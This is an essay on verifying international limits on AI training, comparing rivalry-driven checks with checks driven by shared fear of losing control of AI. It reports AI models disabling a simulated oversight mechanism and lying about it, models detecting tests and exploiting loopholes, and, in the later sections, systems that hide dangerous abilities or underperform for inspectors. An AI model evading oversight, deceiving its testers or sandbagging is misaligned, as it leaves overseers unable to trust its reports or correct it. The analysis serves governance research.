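# Shared fear of uncontrollable AI as a reason for verification, apart from rivalry

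## What verification is and how much cheating it must catch

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on each other's missiles with satellites, data exchanges and, from the late 1980s, inspectors on each other's soil. Researchers now ask how states could check limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The basic reason for doing so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that a state may refuse to restrain its AI development on trust alone, because it might fall to a strategic disadvantage if others carry on.

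A government may want limits on AI because it fears that a rival will use AI to gain an advantage over it, or because it fears that somebody, perhaps one of its own laboratories, will build a system that nobody can control, with ruinous results for every country. Either fear is a reason to check compliance, but it is much less clear that both justify the same amount of checking. A government that fears a shared catastrophe might tolerate more undetected cheating than one that fears a rival, or it might tolerate less. To work out which, we have to start with what inspectors would look at and how much they would miss.

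### Checking declared training runs

Developers train a modern AI system by running a very large calculation, often for months on thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts the system until it performs well. Suppose two states agree to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of calculation, called a compute threshold. Each state then has to verify that the other's declarations are true and that no runs are missing from them. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in the same way, and add that undeclared runs could take place in data centres the inspectors know about or in hidden ones.

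*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing. To test the register, the inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They can also compare the register with the electricity meter, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. If the meter shows full load on nights when the register shows the chips as idle, the inspectors have reason to question the operator.

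Inspectors can then use subtraction to check whether a site could have hidden a training run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips (the figures here are invented) has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. If the inspectors confirm the register's entries for 6.8 million of them, 400,000 are left unexplained. If a training run above the threshold takes 3 million chip-hours, this site cannot have hidden one that month. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as having the operator show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

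But eight such sites together have 3.2 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small facilities. Subtraction also doesn't help with chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. For those, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, since few firms make the chips.

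Inspectors could start counting chips right away if governments let them in. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices needed for more technical checks have not yet been built, or tested against a determined cheat. They also point out that a limit on computation is only a proxy for what governments care about. A state could stay below the limit and still produce dangerous AI.

### Misses, false alarms and deterrence

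Undetected cheating is a violation that the checks miss. The detection probability is the chance that the checks reveal a violation when there is one. A false alarm occurs when the checks point to a violation that did not happen. Inspectors can usually miss fewer violations by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but this causes more false alarms.

When cheating is rare, most accusations can be false even if inspections are fairly accurate. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites in a year and two are cheating. With a low threshold for accusation, they might catch a cheating site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5 per cent of the time. They would then accuse about fifty honest sites and, on average, 1.8 cheating ones, so fewer than one accusation in twenty-five would be correct. With a higher threshold, they might wrongly accuse only one honest site in 200, and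 about one accusation in five would be correct, but they would catch only 60 per cent of cheating sites.

False alarms also do diplomatic damage. In 1987 the US government charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of the treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls from his time at the State Department that six US agencies split three to three on the charge. The dispute was about the correction for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, and the correction in use was much too low. The government withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the original finding, because a reported Soviet violation relieved the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

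Catching cheats matters largely because the prospect of being caught discourages cheating, but that deterrent effect also depends on what a state stands to gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *G* what a state gains by cheating undetected, and *L* the penalty if the other side finds out (perhaps sanctions, or the collapse of an agreement the cheat would rather have kept). If discovery comes early enough to wipe out the gain, a state that cheats gains *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so the average value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This value is negative when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), and a calculating state then does better to comply.

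If cheating is discovered late, the cheater already has the gain. The average value of cheating is then *G* − *pL*, so deterring it requires *p* to be greater than *G*/*L*. If the gain is at least as large as the penalty, no detection probability is high enough to deter cheating.

| Gain (*G*) | Penalty (*L*) | Detection probability that deters, if discovery cancels the gain | Detection probability that deters, if the cheat keeps the gain |
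|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | above 25% | above 33% |
| 10 | 5 | above 67% | none is enough |
| 100 | 30 | above 77% | none is enough |
| 1,000 | 30 | above 97% | none is enough |

Catching 40 per cent of violations is enough to deter cheating only in the top row of the table. Repeated inspections improve the chance of detection. If an annual check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden missile, five independent checks have a 67 per cent chance of finding it at least once. A training run, however, may be over within months. This is one reason the registers matter, since inspectors can still examine them after the chips are being used for other work.

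The strategist Fred Iklé made this argument in 1961, in a passage that *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) quotes. Iklé wrote that the risk of discovery does not deter a violator by itself; the violator must also fear losing more from the victim's reaction than it gains from the violation. He doubted that democratic governments would find it politically easy to react. Deep Cuts, an arms control research project, describes the response to violations as probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Even a treaty with excellent inspectors can fail to deter cheating if potential cheats expect *L* to be small.

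### How governments decide that checking is good enough

No inspection system catches everything, partly because governments do not want one that might. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, explained this in *Beyond the Summit* (1987), a speech about the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. He acknowledged that the Soviets could hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee against this, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same freedom on its own territory, where they might see more than missiles. An earlier dispute over access, about the number of inspections, is one reason the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground explosions.

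Any agreement therefore carries some chance of undetected cheating, and a government has to decide whether it can accept that chance. Verification is adequate if it is good enough for the government to do so. At the 1988 Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, Nitze gave the standard that officials and scholars have quoted ever since. As Hafemeister quotes it from a later Senate report, if the other side went "beyond the limits of the treaty in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect the violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In the notation above, Nitze wanted detection early enough to cancel *G* and was prepared to overlook violations whose *G* was trivial.

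Nitze thought the treaty met the standard even though it might miss some missiles. An army that hid a few could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being detected. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze testified to the Senate that the Soviets could keep a secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability". Senator Jesse Helms was not reassured, and cited a military intelligence estimate that the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 they had declared. Nitze replied that the declared figures were, on the whole, within the range of American estimates.

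Better instruments might have narrowed that range, but the Senate would still have had to decide how many hidden missiles the country could tolerate. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the final evaluation of compliance as essentially political, because leaders must decide whether ambiguous activities are significant and whether the risk is acceptable. American governments have changed their standard for verification more than once. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Reagan's officials thought that too lax and wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response, although the Congressional Research Service judges that the two standards were much the same in practice.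 In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker asked that inspectors also be able to spot patterns of marginal violations. In 1995 *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, on a further nuclear treaty, conceded that there was no consensus on what "military significance" meant but declared all violations significant.

Beliefs about the other side's motives have mattered at least as much as these definitions. In 2002 the Bush administration signed a nuclear arms treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that detailed measures were unnecessary because neither side had an interest in evading the terms. In 2010 the State Department advised Congress that Russian cheating on the New START treaty would not matter much, given the size of American nuclear forces. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services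 Committee wondered why the country had spent time and money negotiating a treaty it expected Russia to violate.

Nitze's standard assumes that an opponent gains from a successful violation, which is why denying "the benefit" counts as a remedy. He was open about this, saying in the 1987 speech that governments negotiate arms control treaties "to limit the military capabilities of our adversary". The assumption obviously holds for a secret missile force, but it becomes doubtful if the violation is building a machine that its own builders cannot control. The violator may then gain nothing that others could deny it, and a response in time to restore the military balance may be too late to prevent the harm.

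### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A system can come to act this way because developers train it rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training can instil something other than what they meant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training because the coin was always there.

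Bengio and colleagues write that a serious loss of control requires three conditions at once. The system must have the abilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use those abilities in harmful ways. And people must have deployed it where it has the access and permissions to do damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" more broadly to include people passively handing over control to machines. A treaty on training runs is more relevant to systems that actively resist human control.

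Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", according to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which is the nearest thing to an official survey of the science. Its advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report gives no single probability. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think such catastrophes implausible, because they believe either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

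The evidence so far does not settle whether AI could become uncontrollable. In one laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what a loss of control would take. Part of that judgement soon became outdated. It rested on agents that could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, and by the end of the year the best agents often completed work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, graded the studies behind the worry and found the case for it weak but "not implausible". It attributes the weakness to immature testing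 methods and says this should not be taken as a finding that the risk is low.

Those methods also have a problem that missile inspectors never faced. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and that some exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release. Examiners might miss such an ability even if the state had not cheated and had truthfully declared its training run, opened its registers and submitted the finished system for examination.

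A government must estimate what a secret training run is worth to a rival, or to itself, before the experts agree. If the sceptics are right, the run yields a more capable system and *G* is a gain, perhaps a very large one. But if the pessimists are right, *G* may be an enormous loss for everyone, including the cheat, who may not know it.

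## Two reasons to verify limits on AI

Two governments could sign the same limit on training runs, one because it fears its rival and the other because it fears losing control of AI. Inspectors could count the same chips for both, but the governments would want them to visit different places and would react differently to what they found.

*Rivalry verification* is checking meant to stop a particular opponent from gaining an advantage. *Common-danger verification* is checking meant to stop anyone from building a system that would endanger all parties. Most governments probably feel both fears to some degree, but imagining governments that feel only one makes it easier to see where their demands differ.

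A state that falls behind a rival can close the gap. If one side secretly builds fifty missiles, the other can build fifty more. But answering a forbidden AI training run with another raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides. Suppose each run independently has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of producing a system that escapes control and does great harm everywhere. If each side carries out one run, the risk to both is almost 10 per cent. After ten runs in total, it is about 40 per cent.

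| | Rivalry verification | Common-danger verification |
|---|---|---|
| Whom inspectors watch | The opponent, and anyone who might be helping it | Everyone able to build a dangerous system, including allies and private companies |
| Which violations matter | Those that give the opponent a significant lead | Those that could produce an uncontrollable system, whoever is ahead |
| Whether the state wants its own laboratories inspected | No, though it may agree in return for access to the opponent's | Yes |
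| Whether it would share safety methods | Not if they help the opponent use AI more effectively | Usually, because a failure abroad would harm it too |
| By when inspectors must find a violation | Before the opponent can use its lead, with time left to respond | Before the system exists, or at the latest before it can escape |

A government that fears only its rival may well have to accept foreign inspectors on its own territory, because the rival will demand the same access it grants. Such a government sees those inspectors as a drawback, as Nitze did. If a government fears losing control of AI, it has its own reason to want somebody to check its laboratories, because their engineers may be wrong about what they have built.

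The two governments also differ over civilian AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This would help a government that wants to know what its opponent's army has, but it would do much less for one that fears loss of control, because a system built to design medicines could escape control as easily as one built to plan battles.

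Safety methods are awkward to share because many have other uses. A training method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. A government worried about its rival would therefore keep the method to itself, while one worried about losing control of AI would normally share it, hesitating only if it also helped others build more capable systems.

Nitze's standard required the United States to detect a hidden missile force in time to respond. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that an AI catastrophe could make later penalties pointless, so verification has to prevent violations as well as deter them. Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by estimating how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate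 for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest building a secure processor into AI chips that would block a training run once it passed the threshold, or until the developer's system had passed the required tests. The processor would restrict domestic laboratories as well as foreign ones.

### Four violations

Suppose that a rival secretly builds a system above the limit and can demonstrate that it is controllable. The demonstration would further alarm a government that fears only its rival, because an army can depend on a controllable system. A government that fears only loss of control would have nothing to fear from this system, but it might still ask when the rival's engineers found out that they could control it. If they found out only after training it, they took the risk that it would be uncontrollable, and the next system they train that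 way may be.

Even people who are relaxed about loss of control have reason to worry about AI, because a perfectly obedient system could still contribute to a war or a dictatorship. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four routes to catastrophe: loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless actors, war between great powers, and the entrenchment of harmful conditions such as a permanent global dictatorship.

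An ally or a domestic company could also build an uncontrollable AI system. A government concerned only with its rival would see no real violation. It might even be pleased, if it believed the company's assurances and thought the system would put it further ahead. For a government that fears loss of control, this would be as bad as the rival building the same system, and inspectors sent only to the rival's data centres would not find it. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superhuman AI to escape control by default, rate the risk of loss of control as high if the United States races to dominate AI through a national project, and by their estimate winning the race would not remove the danger.

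If both rivals break the limit by the same amount, the balance between them is unchanged, and a government that cares only about the balance can accept that. This attitude has precedent. Stein (1990) observes in *Why Nations Cooperate* that most arms control agreements have let both sides increase their arms in a controlled way rather than reduce them. Such a government would still want inspectors to make sure that the violations were equal.

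A government that fears loss of control now has two dangerous runs to worry about, and competition may make each one riskier. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. If haste raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 8 per cent per run, two runs together carry a risk of about 15 per cent.

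Finally, suppose that a state far behind the leaders breaks the limits with a small training run. A government worried about its rivals can probably ignore this, since the state remains far behind. A government worried about loss of control cares only whether the run could produce something dangerous. It might ignore the run too, if danger begins at a hundred times that size. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation, so a run that was harmless with last year's methods may not be harmless with next year's. The state could then build an uncontrollable system while still years behind the leaders.

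### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations argued over a closely related difference in the 1980s and 1990s. A state that pursues absolute gains cares about how well it does for itself, while one that pursues relative gains cares about how well it does compared with others. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses a teaching version in which both sides score −1 if they cooperate and −5 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 0 and the other scores −10.

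A state that cares about its own score would much rather have −1 than −5, so it has a reason to pay for inspectors who can keep both sides from cheating. But if the two states care only about the difference between their scores, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are equally good, because the difference is zero in both. Stein concludes that such competitors have no common interest for an agreement to protect.

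A state that cared only about the difference would also be indifferent between peace and the destruction of both countries. No government thinks like that, but this extreme case shows why a government preoccupied with its rival can be unconcerned about a violation that both sides commit, as in the example of two equal breaches.

Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states live in a dangerous world with no authority above them and must watch what others gain. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that scholars who were optimistic about international institutions misunderstood how these conditions affect a state's willingness to cooperate. He criticized Stein, for example, for claiming to start from the realist picture of the world while assuming that states pursue absolute gains.

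Robert Powell thought the debate was partly about the wrong thing. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991), he used a simple game-theoretic model in which states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. A state need not have a fixed preference for being ahead, but it worries more about a rival's lead when the rival could use that lead against it. This seems the most useful idea for AI, because it means the same government can want rivalry verification for some systems and be content with common-danger verification for others, depending on what it thinks a rival could do with a lead in each.

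Opinions differ on that. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep them off computer networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack in real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can survive falling behind in AI and has less reason to fear doing so. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to become able to disarm it might attack to prevent that.

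Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less so when more than two states compete or when the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993).

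If AI remains mainly a contest between the United States and China, it is close to Snidal's worst case. If more states could build advanced systems, relative gains might be less of an obstacle, but the danger of losing control would be greater because there would be more places where someone could make a mistake.

### Whether a shared fear can enforce an agreement

If everyone dreads the same catastrophe, an agreement to avoid it might seem to need little checking. Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) helps examine this idea by describing two kinds of situation in which states do better by deciding together than alone.

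In a dilemma of common interests, states that choose separately reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Each side can gain by cheating, so an agreement has to define cheating, make it observable and provide for monitoring. Stein's example is the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear arms.

In a dilemma of common aversions, states may disagree about which result is best but share at least one that they want to avoid, and there is more than one stable way to avoid it. For example, it matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. A driver who switches sides risks a crash even if there are no police to punish him. Similarly, pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language use English, because a misunderstanding could cause a crash. Stein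 calls such agreements self-enforcing, in the strict sense that breaking the rule harms the violator immediately, through the violator's own act rather than through retaliation by others.

No government wants uncontrollable AI, but a shared fear of an outcome is not enough to make an agreement enforce itself. It also matters what each party stands to gain by breaking the agreement alone. In Stein's discussion of overgrazing, herders who share a pasture all want to avoid ruining it, yet he classes their problem as a dilemma of common interests. Each herder would most like to be the only one using the pasture, and would rather join in ruining it than hold back while others graze freely. We should therefore be cautious about classing uncontrollable AI as a common aversion just because every government wants to avoid it.

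For a secret training run, let *q* be the chance that the builder loses control, *B* the benefit to the builder if it does not, and *D* the damage to each state if it does. On average, the builder gains (1 − *q*)*B* − *qD*, while every other state loses *qD*. If *B* is 100 and *D* is 1,000, the builder gains on average as long as *q* is below about 9 per cent.

| Chance of losing control | Average result for the builder | Average result for every other state |
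|---|---|---|
| 2% | +78 | −20 |
| 5% | +45 | −50 |
| 20% | −120 | −200 |

In the top two rows, the builder, like the herder, has an incentive to cheat at everyone else's expense. In the bottom row, the builder should also expect to lose from the run, and a government that knew this would refrain without any agreement. Stein would call this a situation without conflict. It isn't a dilemma of common aversions in his sense either, because there is nothing to coordinate.

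But governments do not know *q*, and experts disagree widely about it. A government that puts it at 2 per cent will want to go ahead with a run that a government that puts it at 20 per cent considers reckless. Fear can make inspections unnecessary only if even the most optimistic government able to build such a system thinks the risk is too high. The same applies to laboratories that their governments do not monitor.

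Stein's requirement that the harm be immediate is also hard to meet. An AI system could earn money or win battles for its builder for months before anyone lost control of it. The harm would then spread well beyond the builder, so other states would have good reason to check that the builder was keeping to the limits, even if they thought it was foolishly risking its own future.

The game that governments face depends on what they believe about the technology. A government that would gladly hold back if it were sure others were doing the same faces a trust dilemma, where inspectors mainly provide reassurance. But if one careful builder could keep control of a powerful system and two hurried builders could not, each government would most like to be the only builder, and both would dread building at once. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping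 the other will swerve. Stein treats chicken as a dilemma of common aversions, in which the two sides can agree either that one goes ahead or that both hold back. The agreement that both hold back is an important exception because it does not enforce itself. Each side is tempted to go ahead alone, so each needs assurances about the other.

Fear of uncontrollable AI therefore fits Stein's self-enforcing type only in the unusual case where the builder believes, before it starts, that its own act will soon harm it. Otherwise, common-danger verification serves a real purpose.

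### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Governments also share a fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to do harm. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers this a more important threat from AGI than great-power war. He has in mind individuals and small groups who could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run campaigns to undermine social cohesion.

Washington and Beijing share this danger, since neither wants a private group to release an engineered disease. But it differs from the fear of losing control of AI, because the terrorist's system is doing what its user wants. Better methods of making AI obedient could make it more useful to the terrorist.

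The two fears call for different checks. To prevent misuse, inspectors would check who can use a system, whether it will help with dangerous requests, and how well its developer protects the files needed to run a copy. They could check all this even if the system was trained legally. To prevent loss of control, they would have to ask whether the developer should have trained the system at all, which good security would not settle.

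Barnett and Scher judge that an American national project would carry a low risk of misuse, because few people would have access to its systems, but a high risk of loss of control. A government could thus take the threat of AI terrorism very seriously and concentrate AI development in one well-guarded laboratory without reducing the risk of losing control of AI. When officials speak of risks that all countries share, it therefore matters whether they mean misuse or loss of control.

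### When one system raises both fears

The two kinds of verification are hardest to separate for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. ASI might give its owner a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to put other states at the owner's mercy), or it might escape the owner's control. A government that discovers a rival's secret training run would not know which to expect.

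*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that either result would threaten the survival of other states. They expect states to disable a rival's project before either happens, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the same two motives for this kind of deterrence, and lists its methods as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. But even sabotage depends on something like verification. Barnett and Scher warn that the stand-off is stable only if states can see much of each other's projects.

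Some writers think the more basic question is whether humans would remain in control at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison assumes a system so far beyond us that Fearon's practical obstacles no longer matter, but governments will have to make decisions about much less capable systems.

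The earlier arithmetic can be extended to a state with both fears. Let *A* be the damage the state suffers if its rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it. The state's average loss from the rival's run is then *qD* + (1 − *q*)*A*. If being at the rival's mercy is as bad as a loss of control, so that *A* and *D* are both 1,000, the loss is 1,000 whatever the value of *q*. In this case, a government with both fears behaves towards its rival much as if it had only one. It can decide that it wants the run stopped without settling the scientific dispute about loss of control, and it gains nothing by giving the rival better safety methods, because lowering *q* would not reduce the loss.

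Suppose the same government values a decisive advantage of its own at 1,000. By the formula for the builder, a secret run of its own is worth having, on average, as long as the chance of losing control is below 50 per cent. It could therefore demand that inspectors stop every superintelligence project in the rival's country, and sincerely cite the danger of losing control as its reason, while hoping to complete a project at home. To learn how much that danger matters to a government, one would have to see whether it is willing to have its own projects stopped.

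## What Chinese and Western scientists have asked for together

A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI should be willing to let inspectors into its own laboratories. Since 2023, a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists has been asking governments to allow roughly this kind of inspection, through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four professors started the series: Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

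Participants have signed a statement at each of five meetings. Their shared fear of uncontrollable AI is clear enough in these statements. They have been more hesitant about one state inspecting another, an idea they raised cautiously in 2024 and left out in 2026.

### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Nineteen people signed the statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories warned that terrorists might soon use AI to develop weapons, and saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They wanted governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and make developers submit to independent audits. They also wanted red lines, and if a system crossed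 one, its developer would have to shut down every copy.

Governments would do nearly all of this checking at home, so the United States and China would each learn more about their own laboratories but not much about the other's.

The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five specific red lines. They use "red line" to mean a capability or behaviour that no AI system may have or show, whoever builds it. The signatories listed in the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, include Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed.

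In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories asked governments to register training runs above a compute or capability threshold. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. The audit was the first outside check the group had proposed, although it would cover a country's rules and not necessarily its laboratories.

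### Whether another state could see a breach

| Red line | What it forbids | What another state might see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or build others as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | A copy running on computers outside the developer's control | Copies in the developer's own data centre, and improvements that look like ordinary training |
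| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's power and influence | Money, accounts or computing time that the system acquires abroad | Whether the system was following its owner's orders |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | The results of its own tests on any system it can use | The abilities of a secret system |
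| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Damage from an attack, and its own tests on any system it can use | Who or what launched an attack, and the abilities of a secret system |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | Clumsy attempts | Successful ones |

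The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid systems that have these abilities, even if they never use them. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the systems inside could do, so another state has to test them to find out.

Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities is easy once its developer has released it. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) and test whether it helps a novice to design a pathogen or break into a simulated company network. A state can do this to a rival's published models without a treaty, but it needs one to test the systems that a laboratory or an army keeps to itself, which may well be the most capable.

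Inspectors would find it hard to recognise self-improvement even with good access. If they had confirmed every entry in a data centre's register, they would know how much calculation each training run took, but the chips do the same work whether an engineer or an AI system designed the run. To find out whether a person approved it, the inspectors would need the developer's internal records. They would also have to decide whether an engineer who approves everything the system proposes is exercising control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, so this is already a practical difficulty.

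With power seeking and cyberattacks, it is hard to tell who was responsible. A state whose hospitals go offline knows that somebody has attacked it. If people directed the attack, the damage is just as bad, but the attack does not show that any AI system can mount one by itself. Similarly, a system that buys computing time abroad may be acting on its owner's instructions. The owner then gains the power, which the Beijing red lines do not forbid. The red line on power seeking is also open to argument because it forbids a system only from "unduly" increasing its power.

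### Why deception weakens the other tests

A system that successfully deceives its testers will appear to have crossed none of the lines, including the one against deception, so every reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system can help design a biological weapon (all the figures here are invented). Their test detects the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent. But if half of all dangerous systems recognise the test and hide the ability, the chance after a pass is still about 12 per cent. If every dangerous system does this, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

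Repeating a test hardly helps, because a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise the next. In the example where half the dangerous systems can hide, passing five tests instead of one reduces the remaining risk only from 12 to 11 per cent. Five independent checks for a hidden missile, by contrast, are much better than one.

A system that explains how to make a pathogen during a test has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may be hiding the ability. Deception therefore does more harm to a government seeking reassurance than to one seeking grounds for an accusation. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now demand. That seems too strong for failed tests, but it is a fair worry about passed ones.

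The Beijing signatories were thinking of a system that misleads its own designers and regulators. Foreign inspectors would also have to consider that a government could train a system to do badly whenever foreigners tested it. The inspectors could not tell such a system from one that really was less capable.

Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without relying on the AI system's honesty. This is a good reason to keep compute thresholds alongside the red lines, even though the amount of computation only roughly indicates how dangerous a system is.

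### Venice and checks between states

The scientists met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the red lines. The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), was the first in which they foresaw states verifying one another's conduct. Its signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic; Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist; an official of Singapore's technology regulator; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

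In economics, a public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, such as the eradication of smallpox. AI safety fits this definition, since a country that spends nothing on preventing a disaster still benefits if others prevent it. Each country would therefore like the others to pay, and Stein's herders face the same temptation. This is a reason to check what states do.

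The signatories asked states to make AI safety "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity, distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They meant competition over AI capabilities, which they did not expect to end soon. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Such a regime would also restrict capabilities, because a forbidden model might have put its builder ahead. Rivalry should be easier to keep out of joint research on testing than out of a decision to stop somebody's project. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also wants Chinese and American scientists to work together on verifiable safety, but admits that verification cannot take all the politics out of the technology.

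The signatories wanted each country to check its own developers first. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability suggesting that a system is getting close to a red line. The developer of a system above a threshold would have to give its government a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also forbid further training until outside experts had approved the safety case. The signatories asked for these measures because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

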